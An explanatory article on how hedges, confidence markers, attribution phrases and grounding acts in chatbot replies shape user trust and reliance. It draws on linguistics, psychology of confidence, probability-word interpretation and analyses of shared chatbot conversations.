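# Linguistic cues of knowing and understanding in chatbot replies, and their effect on user trust

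## What counts as a sign of knowing or understanding, and what is trust?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which produce text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time. Many of their sentences contain wording that people use with one another to show what they know, how sure they are, or whether they have understood what someone else meant. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists study how this wording affects readers, because readers who cannot easily check an answer often judge it by how it sounds.

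Suppose that someone planning a trip asks a chatbot about trains from Lisbon to Porto and gets this invented reply:

> I understand that you want to reach Porto before lunch. According to travel experts, the morning trains fill up early. The fast train takes 2 hours and 50 minutes. I'm not sure, but you can probably change the ticket for free.

| Words in the reply | Kind of cue | What the words suggest | What would make the suggestion true |
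|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand that you want to reach Porto before lunch" | Acknowledgement | The chatbot has grasped the request | The user does want to arrive before lunch |
| "According to travel experts" | Attribution phrase | People with expertise support the claim | Such experts exist and hold this view |
| "The fast train takes 2 hours and 50 minutes" | Plain statement | The matter is settled | The timetable gives that time |
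| "I'm not sure, but", "probably" | Hedge | The claim about the ticket may be wrong | The model's own certainty about it is low |

What the traveller does next is also a separate matter. One traveller books the nine o'clock train because of the reply, and another checks the railway's timetable first. People can believe a false suggestion or ignore a true one.

### Certainty, doubt and the verb "know"

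An epistemic marker is a word or phrase that shows how strongly a speaker commits to a statement. Strengtheners express certainty ("I'm sure", "undoubtedly"), while hedges, which some papers call weakeners, express doubt ("maybe", "I'm not sure, but"). In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) catalogued 76 different strengtheners and 105 different hedges from the answers of nine language models.

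Linguists divide these groups further. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) studies how such expressions affect language models when they appear in a question. Its typology separates approximators, such as "about" or "somewhat", from plausibility shields, such as "I think", which lower the speaker's commitment. Linguists disagree about whether "I think" is a hedge, but it is more useful than an approximator for judging reliability, since a speaker can say "about three hours" with complete certainty.

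"I think" also contains a mental-state verb, a verb that credits the speaker with a state of mind. "Know", "believe" and "understand" are others, and they commit the speaker to different things. "Ana thinks that the train leaves at nine, but it leaves at ten" describes an ordinary mistake, but the sentence would contradict itself if "knows" replaced "thinks". Linguists call "know" a factive verb because "X knows that p" presupposes that the statement p is true. The philosopher Timothy Williamson likewise describes knowing as a factive attitude. So if a train journey takes longer than 2 hours and 50 minutes, "I know that the train takes 2 hours and 50 minutes" is false, while the same sentence with "I think" can still accurately report an opinion.

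The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* describes a dissenting argument by the philosopher Allan Hazlett, who points out that people use "know" for things that turned out false. For example, someone speaking loosely might say that many people "knew" Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election. Most specialists treat this use as exaggeration. Even if Hazlett is right about the grammar, someone who hears "I know" before the result is in will normally think the speaker is vouching for the claim.

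On the traditional analysis, a person knows something only if it is true, they believe it, and the belief is justified. Most philosophers now think even these three conditions are not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who flips a coin and is confident, for no reason, that it will land tails. If it does, he was right, but he did not know it would. So a correct answer from a chatbot does not by itself make "I know" true. A reader can check whether the answer is right without first deciding whether a chatbot has beliefs.

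A plain statement signals confidence even without an epistemic marker, as when someone asks for the capital of Mauritania and gets the answer "It's Nouakchott". In *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, the philosopher Matthew Benton defends the view that people who state something outright present themselves as knowing it, because the rule for such statements is to assert only what you know.

Much of his evidence comes from sentences that sound wrong. "It is raining but I do not know it is" could well be true, yet a listener would be puzzled by anyone who said it. "Perhaps it is raining, but I don't know" sounds fine. Listeners also feel entitled to ask "How do you know?" after an unhedged claim, even though the speaker never mentioned knowledge. And "I don't know" is a good reason for not answering "What time is the meeting?"

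Other philosophers propose a weaker rule. Matt Weiner holds that a statement need only be true, and Jennifer Lackey that it must be reasonable for the speaker to believe it. Benton replies that these rules do not easily explain the sentence about rain, since a person could have good reason to believe both halves of it. This disagreement has limited importance for readers of chatbots, because on each account a plain statement presents a claim as true or well supported, and a hedge partly withdraws that. A reply with no epistemic markers therefore still expresses confidence. People seem to read such replies this way. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on plain statements about as often as on strengtheners.

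### Appeals to authority and signs of competence

An attribution phrase appeals to an outside authority, with or without a source that the reader can open. Its force depends on the authority. In their 2023 typology, Zhou and colleagues group "According to Wikipedia" with "I heard" because both indicate where information came from, and they note that such phrases can express either certainty or doubt. They also separate phrases that name a source from phrases like "They said". The phrase "Travel experts" in the Porto reply sounds authoritative even though it doesn't identify any particular expert.

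*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) discusses a similar example: "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." The sentence mentions a notice without showing it. A link would let the reader inspect the notice, and an offer to look it up would let the reader ask for more. Even a link proves little until someone opens it and finds that the page supports the claim. The difference between mentioning a source and providing one matters in practice because Biswas and Lin found that chatbots use the language of attribution far more often than they supply a web address.

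Other cues, such as technical terms, can suggest competence without mentioning confidence or sources. In *Linguistic-Based Reflection on Trust Calibration in Conversations with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Belosevic and Buschmeier (2024) list numbers, references to experts and lexical alignment (reusing the other person's words) among the cues people use to show that they deserve trust. They hypothesize that a language model may produce such cues by accident, simply because those words are likely to come next. When a person gives an exact figure, such as "2 hours and 50 minutes", it is some evidence that they looked it up, perhaps in a timetable. A language model can produce an exact figure as easily as a vague one, so its exact figures are weaker evidence that it consulted a source.

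### Conversational grounding

Conversational grounding is the process by which speakers establish that they have understood each other well enough to go on. The standard account is *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989). Under its grounding criterion, speaker and listener must mutually believe that the listener has understood what the speaker meant well enough for their current purposes.

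On this account, a contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one recorded example, a man asks how much time off somebody called Norman gets. His partner says "pardon", so he repeats the question, and the partner replies "oh, only Friday and Monday". The man had spoken the whole question the first time, but he had not yet succeeded in asking it. By saying "oh", the partner claimed to understand, and the answer gave better evidence of understanding. If the partner had replied "about six hundred pounds a month", the man would have seen at once that his partner had taken the question to be about pay.

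Clark and Schaefer rank five kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. continued attention
2. starting a relevant next turn
3. an acknowledgement, such as a nod or "uh huh"
4. a demonstration, such as a paraphrase of what the speaker meant
5. a display, which repeats the speaker's words exactly

A bare "I understand" therefore ranks in the middle. "I understand that you want to reach Porto before lunch" is stronger because it adds a paraphrase that the user can correct. But the ranking describes people and may not fully apply to chatbots, because a program can copy a user's words exactly without understanding them.

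How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what is at stake and on how they are communicating. Clark and Brennan (1991) argue in *Grounding in Communication* that people look for positive signs of understanding, not just an absence of complaints, and that they look harder when details matter. For example, callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back word for word more than 70% of the time. The medium determines which signs are available and how much effort they take. People typing to each other cannot see a puzzled look as they could face to face, although they can reread what the other wrote. Someone typing to a chatbot also has no face to read, so they have to judge its understanding from its words alone.

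A grounding act is a move that builds or checks shared understanding. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) studies three of them. An acknowledgement ("I see") directly signals understanding. A clarifying question tries to head off a misunderstanding, as when a student says she is leader of her class, "like the president or mayor", and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" A follow-up question asks for more and so implies that the listener has already understood, as in "Are you happy about the new position?" To tell the two kinds of question apart, the paper suggests putting "O.K." in front. If that sounds awkward, the question is probably a clarifying one.

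Definitions like these affect what researchers count. Shaikh and colleagues count a message as an acknowledgement only if acknowledging is all it does. The opening of the Porto reply would not qualify because the message goes on to give information, though a reader may well take "I understand" as a sign of being understood.

Writers on artificial intelligence also use "grounding" in an unrelated sense, to mean having evidence for a claim. Biswas and Lin use it this way when they compare claims of grounding with sources that a reader can inspect. Norman's case shows the difference between the two senses. "About six hundred pounds a month" might be an accurate figure for his pay, taken from a payslip, and it would still show that conversational grounding had failed. "Only Friday and Monday" shows that the partner understood the question, but he could be wrong about the days. When a chatbot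 correctly restates what a user wants, the user learns something about how it handled the question but very little about whether the answer is right.

### Wording that suggests a mind

Phrases like "I understand" can also affect what a reader thinks the chatbot is. Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to things that are not human. In *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 395 examples of machine-written text that somebody had described as human-like or harmful, and sorted the wording into 19 types. The examples came from 50 articles, posts and other sources.

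One type, expressions of intelligence, covers wording that suggests a system thinks, reasons, remembers or understands. Examples include "I understand your interest", from Anthropic's Claude 2, and another system's claim that it would remember a conversation for months or years. A second type, expressions of self-assessment, suggests that a system can evaluate its own knowledge and actions. It includes admissions of error, "I don't know", "maybe" and "try", which implies that the attempt might fail. Another type covers pretence, including posing as an expert. Microsoft's Bing Chat did this openly when it called itself "a leading expert in time and clocks". A subtler example in the taxonomy is ChatGPT's advice on rinsing an eye after a chemical splash, which sounds like a clinician's but never mentions expertise.

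DeVrio and colleagues accept that a hedge can warn people that an answer may be wrong, but they add that it can also make a system seem more human and "a good judge of its own limitations". A hedge may therefore lower trust in one claim and raise it in others. In the Porto reply, "I'm not sure" lowers confidence in the claim about changing tickets. But a reader who concludes that the chatbot can tell what it does and does not know also has a reason to believe the journey time, which came without a hedge. How good that reason is depends on how closely the model's hedges match its mistakes.

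The taxonomy includes anything the researchers thought someone might see as human-like. They did not measure how readers reacted, so it cannot show how strong any of these effects is.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system is competent, honest or well-meaning enough to depend on, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its answer. Biswas and Lin take the same distinction from research on how people work with machines. Trust and reliance often go together, but a traveller with two minutes to spare may follow a chatbot she distrusts, and another may trust it and still check the timetable because missing the train would be expensive. Researchers who study saved conversations can see what users typed next, but mostly cannot see what users believed or did afterwards.

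Overreliance means accepting answers that are wrong. It is one of four possible outcomes:

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | The user benefits | The user loses a good answer |
| **Answer is wrong** | Overreliance: the user acts on a mistake | The user avoids a mistake |

If users simply trust a chatbot more, they tend to move from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, which helps them in the top row but hurts them in the bottom one.

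Zhou and colleagues designed a trivia game in which the score depends entirely on how well players tell right answers from wrong ones. Players earned one point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for choosing to look the answer up. Half of the answers were wrong. Over 50 questions, a player who accepts everything gains 25 points and loses 25, ending with zero, the same as a player who accepts nothing. Accepting 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones also gives zero. Accepting 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones gives 20 minus 5, or 15 points.

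How confident a user should be before accepting an answer depends on the stakes. Suppose the user gains one unit from a right answer and loses L units from a wrong one, and the answer has probability c of being right. Accepting it gains the user c − L(1 − c) units on average, which is positive only when c is greater than L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% when the loss equals the gain, and 90% when the loss is nine times the gain. Checking an answer takes time in real life, unlike in the game, which lowers the threshold somewhat.

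A reply's wording can help users tell right answers from wrong ones if it varies with accuracy. Calibration is the match between expressed confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a chatbot attaches "I'm 90% sure" to 100 answers and 90 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level, despite the ten mistakes. Words are harder to score than percentages, since "probably" has no agreed value. Zhou and colleagues use the term linguistic calibration for the match between a model's accuracy and its epistemic markers as users perceive them. Even perfect calibration may not show users which answers to doubt, as when a chatbot is right 60% of the time and attaches "60% sure" to every answer. Belosevic and Buschmeier use "trust calibration" to mean users adjusting their trust to what the chatbot deserves.

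Calibration compares the confidence a model expresses with the facts. Faithfulness is how closely that confidence matches the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. Researchers estimate internal confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers or from how consistently it repeats an answer. Suppose a model learned from an old timetable and gives the same journey time in all of 20 attempts. "I'm certain that it takes 2 hours and 50 minutes" would then faithfully express its internal confidence, even if the journey now takes longer.

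## How do people judge what another speaker knows?

People learn to interpret "I'm sure" and "I think" by talking with other people, and they bring those habits to chatbots. Psychologists have recorded what speakers do when they are unsure of an answer and have asked listeners how much a speaker seemed to know.

### Pauses, "um" and the feeling of knowing

In 1993 the psychologists Vicki Smith and Herbert Clark put 40 general knowledge questions to each of 25 students in conversation. *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (Clark and Fox Tree, 2002) describes how one student, when asked which sport awards the Stanley Cup, stayed silent for 1.4 seconds, said "um", waited another second and answered "hockey". Afterwards the students rated how strongly they felt they would recognise the right answer to each question, which psychologists call the feeling of knowing. A multiple-choice test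 then showed whether they could.

When students had a weaker feeling of knowing, they answered more slowly and more often used rising intonation, "uh" and "um", and face-saving remarks such as hedges. But they said "I don't know" faster when they had no idea than when the answer seemed within reach. Smith and Clark saw two motives for showing doubt, according to *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty* (Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues, 2003). Showing doubt keeps speakers from implying that they are certain of a shaky answer, and it makes them look less foolish if the answer is wrong.

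When students said "um", their answers came 8.83 seconds after the question on average, compared with 2.65 seconds when they said "uh" and 2.23 seconds when they said neither. They had apparently estimated how long the search would take before they finished it. Clark and Fox Tree conclude that "uh" and "um" are ordinary English words, which speakers choose to announce a short delay or a long one. The psycholinguist Willem Levelt had treated "uh" as only a symptom of trouble. If Levelt is right, a filler is better evidence of doubt, because a symptom is harder to fake than a chosen word.

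Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, tested whether listeners notice these cues. They repeated the quiz, played the recorded responses to other people and asked how much each speaker seemed to know. Listeners gave lower ratings to answers that came late or with rising intonation, and higher ratings to an "I don't know" that came late. In another experiment, they edited the recordings so that responses began after either one second or five. Listeners rated the one-second answers higher, and again "I don't know" showed the reverse. A pause containing a filler had a stronger effect than a silent one. But the experiments did not support the idea that "uh" and "um" differ in meaning, so listeners may miss a distinction that speakers make quite reliably.

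Swerts and colleagues repeated the quiz in Dutch, filming 20 speakers and collecting 800 responses. Speakers rated their feeling of knowing from 1 to 7. The average was 6.54 for immediate answers and 5.24 for delayed ones. For responses like "I don't know", it was 2.40 without a delay and 3.81 with one. Unsure speakers also looked away more often and made more odd expressions. Observers could tell strong feelings of knowing from weak ones using only the sound or only the silent video, and did best with both.

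These studies show that listeners can judge a speaker's confidence, but the same cues seem to be less reliable signs of whether the speaker is right. In the Dutch quiz, feeling of knowing averaged 6.55 for correct answers and 5.29 for incorrect ones, which is still well above the middle of the scale. In *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues*, Yılmaz, Furman and colleagues (2025) had 50 people think aloud while answering 40 questions each. Disfluencies (fillers, repetitions and self-corrections) went with lower confidence after the answer, but had no relation to accuracy or to the feeling of knowing that participants reported before answering. The difference from Smith and Clark may come from the timing of the ratings or from thinking aloud, which makes everyone hesitate.

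Listeners also overlook some cues. In the same study, speakers who gestured more were more confident of their answers. But in *Assessing others' knowledge through their speech disfluencies and gestures*, Avcı, Özer and colleagues (2025) found that gestures made no difference to how knowledgeable people thought speakers were when watching videos of them giving directions. Disfluency lowered the ratings in both of their studies. Dolan (2025), in *Confident gestures fail to mask the uncertainty signaled by speech disfluencies*, reports that 42 Turkish speakers watched spontaneous clips in the first study and 43 others watched an actress in the second. Viewers rated the actress as less knowledgeable when she stumbled, even though her stumbles were scripted and revealed nothing about what she knew.

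### What disappears in fluent text

A typed answer has no intonation or facial expression, and usually no "um". Removing these cues can affect whether people believe the claim, as well as what they think of the speaker. In *The impact of speech disfluencies on the believability and recall of sentences*, disfluencies changed listeners' judgements of whether sentences were true. Rising intonation had a similar effect on fluent sentences, which suggests that listeners were reasoning about how certain the speaker was, rather than finding smooth sentences truer because they are easier to process.

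Human writing lacks these cues too. A reader of an encyclopedia can't see which entries its author struggled with. However, people usually produce polished prose by revising it, which gives them time to check their facts. A chatbot can write a polished answer immediately, so its polish is weaker evidence that anyone checked the facts. Its delays are also hard to interpret, because they depend on the length of the reply, how busy the company's computers are, and whether the system works through a problem before it replies. Readers deciding how much to trust a chatbot's claim therefore have to rely mostly on its epistemic markers.

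### What number does "probably" stand for?

Epistemic markers are harder to interpret because people don't all give them the same meaning. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) combined 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 in which people translated such expressions into percentages. The averages for 35 expressions rose fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50%. For 29 of the 35 expressions, results differed between studies by more than chance would explain.

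*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies of how laypeople interpret English expressions of probability, mostly in medical settings. Only four of the studies reported the lowest and highest individual answers, so the last column has gaps.

| Expression | Average across studies | Lowest and highest study averages | Lowest and highest individual answers |
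|---|---|---|---|
| "unlikely" | 18% | 13% and 27% | 0% and 85% |
| "possible" | 43% | 37% and 62% | not reported |
| "probable" | 70% | 66% and 74% | 20% and 100% |
| "likely" | 72% | 66% and 94% | not reported |
| "very likely" | 84% | 75% and 93% | 20% and 100% |

On average, people rank probability words in a sensible order, but individual readers vary so much that one person's "unlikely" can mean a higher probability than another's "probable". Vogel and colleagues cite a study in which estimates for "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%. A reader who needs 90% certainty before acting would go ahead if they took "likely" to mean 95%, but would check first if they took it to mean 50%.

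Probability words are also vague to a single reader, so Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, described a word's meaning with a curve instead of a single number. The curve, called a membership function, gives every probability a value from 0 (the word doesn't fit at all) to 1 (the word fits completely). For one reader, "probable" might have a value of 0 at 40%, 0.5 at 60% and 1 at 75%. Two readers can agree that 75% is "probable" and still disagree about 60%.

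People also use different words for the same probability. Dhami and Wallsten (2005), in *Interpersonal comparison of subjective probabilities*, describe an earlier experiment in which 20 participants came up with 111 different phrases for 11 probabilities. In their own experiment, they found that when each person's phrases were ranked from least to most probable, phrases with the same rank had similar meanings. For example, if Ana says "maybe", "likely" and "certain" where Ben says "possible", "probable" and "no doubt", then her "likely" means roughly what his "probable" means. Friends and colleagues have many chances to learn how each other's phrases rank.

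That learning works only if each speaker is consistent, and researchers disagree about how consistent people are. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that several reviews found individuals fairly stable in how they interpret a word, but other studies found that the meaning shifts with context, such as how common the event is. In the health studies, the average interpretation of "rare" was 14% for a mild event and 10% for a severe one.

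Official definitions have not settled what words like "likely" mean. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists three definitions of "likely": 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% for NATO. Readers may also not know the official definition. The European Commission's guidelines for medicine leaflets reserve "rare" for side effects that occur in 0.01–0.1% of cases, but Andreadis and colleagues found that laypeople took it to mean about 10%, which is at least a hundred times too high.

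Numbers are less ambiguous than words. Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten (1989) cite an experiment in which people judged the same events in both numbers and words, and the numerical judgements were more precise and consistent. Andreadis and colleagues compared 12 groups, and in 10 of them most participants preferred to receive numbers, alone or with words. But a number is useful only if the speaker has a good basis for it. Developers can also use averages from human studies to choose a model's hedges. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) does this by matching "likely" to an internal confidence of 55–70%, though a reader who takes "likely" to mean 95% will still misunderstand it.

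### When does a hedge cost credibility?

Hedges affect how people see the speaker as well as how probable a claim seems. In *Speech Style and Impression Formation in a Court Setting*, Bonnie Erickson and colleagues (1978) had people hear or read a witness's testimony. The evidence was the same in every version, but some versions used a "powerless" style, with many hedges, hesitations, questioning intonations and intensifiers such as "very". Participants found the witness more credible in the "powerful" style, which had few of these features.

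This experiment is often cited as evidence against hedging, but it changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the hedges contributed. Intensifiers such as "very" complicate the result because they were part of the less credible style even though they sound emphatic. A witness who uses a lot of emphasis may sound as if the plain facts weren't enough.

In six later studies, the marketing researchers Demi Oba and Jonah Berger found that some hedges are more persuasive than others. Hedges that suggest a higher probability persuade better, so "probably" is more persuasive than "possibly". First-person hedges such as "it seems to me" are also more persuasive than impersonal ones such as "it seems". Oba and Berger attribute both effects to how confident the speaker appears.

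The second result is slightly surprising, because "it seems to me" looks more modest than "it seems" in limiting the statement to one person's view. But it also identifies someone who holds that view and can answer for it, while "it seems" leaves open whether anyone does. A speaker who switches from "it seems" to "it seems to me" becomes more convincing without learning anything new, so a hedge's persuasiveness doesn't show whether it is deserved.

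### Confidence and being caught out

Paul Price and Eric Stone (2004) asked people to compare two imaginary financial advisers, each of whom gave percentage chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme percentages than the results justified. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that adviser knew more. Price and Stone attributed this to a confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that the more confident person is better informed.

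A listener with nothing else to go on will do better by following the more confident speaker, provided that confidence and accuracy go together in that setting. They did in the Dutch quiz, where speakers felt surer of their correct answers than of their incorrect ones.

People can stop treating confidence as a sign of knowledge when they learn how accurate a speaker is. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) showed participants testimony that turned out to contain an error. The error hurt the credibility of witnesses who had been confident about the mistaken detail more than that of witnesses who had been tentative about it. The less confident witness could then seem more credible than the confident one.

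Tenney and colleagues argue that people forgive a hedged mistake because they look for a match between a speaker's confidence and accuracy. On their account, people trust confidence by default because they assume this match exists until they see evidence against it. Suppose two witnesses each make ten statements, and eight of each witness's statements are right. One witness is certain of all ten, while the other is certain of the eight correct statements and doubtful about the other two. They are equally accurate, but a jury can tell which statements to believe only from the second witness's wording.

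To correct that assumption, listeners need to learn that a claim was wrong and remember how confidently the speaker made it. The researchers supplied both facts in Tenney's experiments, but elsewhere people may have to look for them. Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun (2013) found in *Cheap Talk and Credibility* that confident but inaccurate advisers lost credibility when participants could see their record. When the record was missing or cost money to see, confident advisers were influential whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in paying to see a confident adviser's record, even though it could have shown that the adviser was inaccurate.

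Even a diligent listener has to check many claims to learn how reliable a speaker's confidence is. Suppose a speaker is right 90% of the time when sounding certain, and the errors are independent. The chance that ten confident claims are all correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. So a listener who checks ten such claims and finds no mistakes could easily be dealing with a speaker who is wrong one time in ten. Attention also matters, since adults in a later study by Tenney and colleagues made less use of information about calibration while doing a second task.

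### Epistemic vigilance, and speakers that are not people

Dan Sperber and colleagues named the general ability behind these judgements in their paper *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). They argue that people depend so heavily on what others tell them that communication would stop being worthwhile if they couldn't guard against error and deceit. On their account, people assess whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and compare the claim with what they already believe. People can be vigilant and still trust others, much as pedestrians on a busy street walk close to strangers while staying ready to step aside.

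Several cues that people use to assess a source depend on facts about human beings. A person's hesitation comes from the same memory search that produces the answer, so it gives some information about how the search went. A chatbot's hedge might reflect the model's internal confidence or just be a common way to phrase such an answer, and the reader can't tell which from the words.

People also have a reputation to protect. Smith and Clark's students hedged partly to avoid looking foolish, and Tenney's confident witnesses lost credibility when they made mistakes. A chatbot cannot be embarrassed, although the company that sells it can lose customers. A public correction might make a colleague more cautious, but catching a chatbot in a confident error does not normally make it more cautious with the next user.

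A chatbot's past behaviour may also be a poorer guide than a person's. Ana can learn what Ben means by "probable" because he stays the same person from week to week. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot without renaming the chatbot, and the new model may hedge differently. Fluency on a topic and exact figures are also weaker evidence of knowledge when they come from a language model than when they come from a person.

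Honesty is even harder to judge. Listeners consider whether a person has a reason to mislead them. But a chatbot can give a false answer without any such reason, so a user who sees no motive for deception has ruled out only one source of error.

People can judge the content of a reply in the same way whether it came from a person or a chatbot. A regular traveller who reads that the fast train from Lisbon to Porto takes 50 minutes will notice the mistake. But someone who has never been to Portugal may miss it, and is more likely to have needed to ask.

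## Which of these phrases do chatbots use in real conversations?

Researchers have studied this question in two ways. Some search saved chats for particular phrases and look at what the user typed next. Others compare what a model and a person say at the same point in a conversation.

Biswas and Lin searched two collections of conversations. The first, *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), contains conversations that users of five chatbots had made public through share links. The second, WildChat, contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to be recorded in return for free access. Neither sample is representative, because people share chats they consider worth sharing, and WildChat users knew that researchers might read theirs.

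Biswas and Lin paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave them 489,283 pairs from 98,007 English conversations. In 368,644 of these, which they call qualifying pairs, the answer contained something a user could check and the user's reply engaged with it.

To find the phrases, the researchers wrote a list of text patterns for each kind of wording, drawing on studies of hedging and similar language, and removed patterns that often matched the wrong wording. For example, they dropped the bare word "think" because it often introduces an opinion without expressing doubt. They counted an answer as containing a hedge if it matched any pattern on the hedge list, so one "may be" in a long answer was enough.

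One person then checked about 20 flagged answers for each list. The attribution list was right 67% of the time, the hedge list 72% and the strengthener list 85%. Nobody measured how many phrases the lists missed.

### Attribution phrases and links

Attribution phrases such as "research suggests" appeared in 31.9% of qualifying answers and written web addresses in 1.33%, a ratio of about 24 to 1. If only 67% of the flagged phrases were real attributions, their share falls to 21.4% and the ratio to 16 to 1. The 67% figure comes from a sample of only 20 answers, so Biswas and Lin also tried accuracies from 43% to 85%, which gave ratios from about 10 to 1 to 20 to 1. Answers with an attribution phrase were hardly more likely than others to contain a web address (correlation 0.03).

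The count of web addresses is probably too low, and the corrected ratios don't account for that. Yan and colleagues used privacy software to remove personal details from ShareChat, and they list web addresses among the things it removed. That might help explain why only 0.5% of answers from Perplexity, a search product built around citing sources, contained a web address, compared with 2.5% in WildChat.

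Chatbots also show sources in buttons and side panels, and saved chats include these sources for some products but not others. Yan and colleagues found sources attached to 57% of conversations with Grok and 49% of those with Perplexity. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 1.33% figure, which is a share of answers rather than conversations, but they suggest that many users saw sources that the 1.33% figure does not count.

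Perplexity allows a fairer test because its saved chats have a place for sources. Biswas and Lin searched its answers for a stricter list of phrases that sound like citations and found them in 10.3% of the answers. Of those, 39.8% had no link or source in the saved chat. So about 4% of all Perplexity answers seemed to cite something that a reader of the saved chat could not open, though the original user may have seen a source on screen.

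Even an answer that cites a source may leave most of its claims unsupported. *WildClaims* (2025) extracted 121,905 factual claims from 7,587 messages in WildChat, about 16 per message. It estimates that 18% to 51% of conversations contain a claim that needs checking, depending on the method, though some methods give estimates as high as 76%.

The products also differed in wording. Attribution phrases from Biswas and Lin's lists appeared in 47% of Grok's answers, and hedges in 62%. Among ChatGPT answers in ShareChat, hedges appeared in 46.7% of those from reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, and 37.1% of those from other models. Experiments with models from 2023 found hedges rare, but a long answer can include a hedge about a side issue and still state its main claim plainly. The comparison can't show that Grok hedges more than its rivals on the same question, because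 each product's users asked about different things at different times.

### What users type next

A language model sorted users' replies into three groups. If a chatbot said the fast train from Lisbon to Porto takes 2 hours and 50 minutes, a user could ask for evidence ("Where does it say that?"), dispute the answer ("The timetable says three hours"), or accept it ("Which station does it leave from?").

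Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of qualifying pairs and accepted it in the other 71.3%. A human coder agreed with 89% of the labels for requests, 92% for disputes and 81% for acceptances. With only one coder, it is unclear whether other people would classify the pairs the same way. Someone who asked about the station may also have checked the journey time on the railway's website, which the saved chat would not show.

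Biswas and Lin then tested whether certain wording in chatbot answers was associated with certain user replies, adjusting for the topic, the model, the length of the answer and its place in the conversation. The ratio of evidence requests to acceptances was 1.10 times as high after answers with hedges as after answers without them. The ratio of disputes to acceptances was 1.04 times as high. This difference between requests and disputes was small, but it was the only statistically reliable one among the nine kinds of wording they could compare.

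Attribution phrases also went with slightly more requests for evidence (1.18) and disputes (1.07). Strengtheners went with slightly more disputes (1.08) but had no clear association with requests for evidence. These results therefore show no sign that an appeal to authority stops users from asking questions.

However, these associations don't show that the wording caused the replies. In a version of the analysis with simpler adjustments, answers containing a web address had especially high figures, 1.73 for requests and 1.86 for disputes. But users who already doubt a chatbot are more likely to ask it for links and may keep doubting it afterwards, so the links may not have made them suspicious. Experiments that add or remove sources at random can separate these explanations.

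The association with hedges also varied by task. In this table, 1.00 means hedges made no difference to the ratio of requests or disputes to acceptances.

| Task | Requests for evidence after a hedge | Disputes after a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Technical help | 1.08 | 0.86 |
| Seeking information | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Writing | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Practical guidance | 0.99 | 1.04 |

Technical help stands out because hedges were associated with fewer disputes. This may be because a user whose program still crashes has less to object to if the chatbot only said that a change might help. People in Tenney's experiments were similarly forgiving of tentative witnesses. In information seeking, refusals were much more strongly associated than hedges with both requests (1.83) and disputes (2.93).

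An answer's wording does little to predict how the user will reply. Biswas and Lin tried to predict replies and scored their predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the answer's wording, links and other features scored 0.551, and those based on the topic, the type of request and the place in the conversation scored slightly higher, at 0.592.

### How models compare with people in the same conversation

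Phrase lists can't show whether a chatbot should have asked a question instead of answering. In a 2023 study, Shaikh and colleagues examined this by giving models real conversations between people, 100 from each of three settings: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. In each conversation, one person had an expert role, such as the teacher.

For each message the expert had written, the researchers gave the model the conversation up to that point and had it write the expert's next message. They tested GPT-4's labels against their own, then used it to label the grounding acts in both versions. The table shows the percentage of messages containing each act, with GPT-3.5 playing the expert.

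| Setting | Follow-up questions: human / model | Acknowledgements: human / model | Clarifying questions: human / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.9 / 1.1 | 3.1 / 0.0 |
| English lessons | 12.0 / 11.6 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 3.8 / 0.6 |
| Persuasion | 8.2 / 1.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 | 0.3 / 0.0 |

On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than human messages to contain a grounding act. In one example, a person seeking support said that friends at work were upset because she was leaving for a new job. The human supporter asked whether she was happy about it, while GPT-3.5 said it could understand why she felt down and immediately began reassuring her. The study did not count GPT-3.5's "I can understand" as an acknowledgement because more text followed it.

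The model also used grounding acts at different points in the conversation than people did. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For follow-up questions in emotional support, kappa was 0.36 between two humans and 0.12 between GPT-3.5 and a human. People often disagree about when to ask, so a model's reply can be reasonable even if it differs from what one supporter did.

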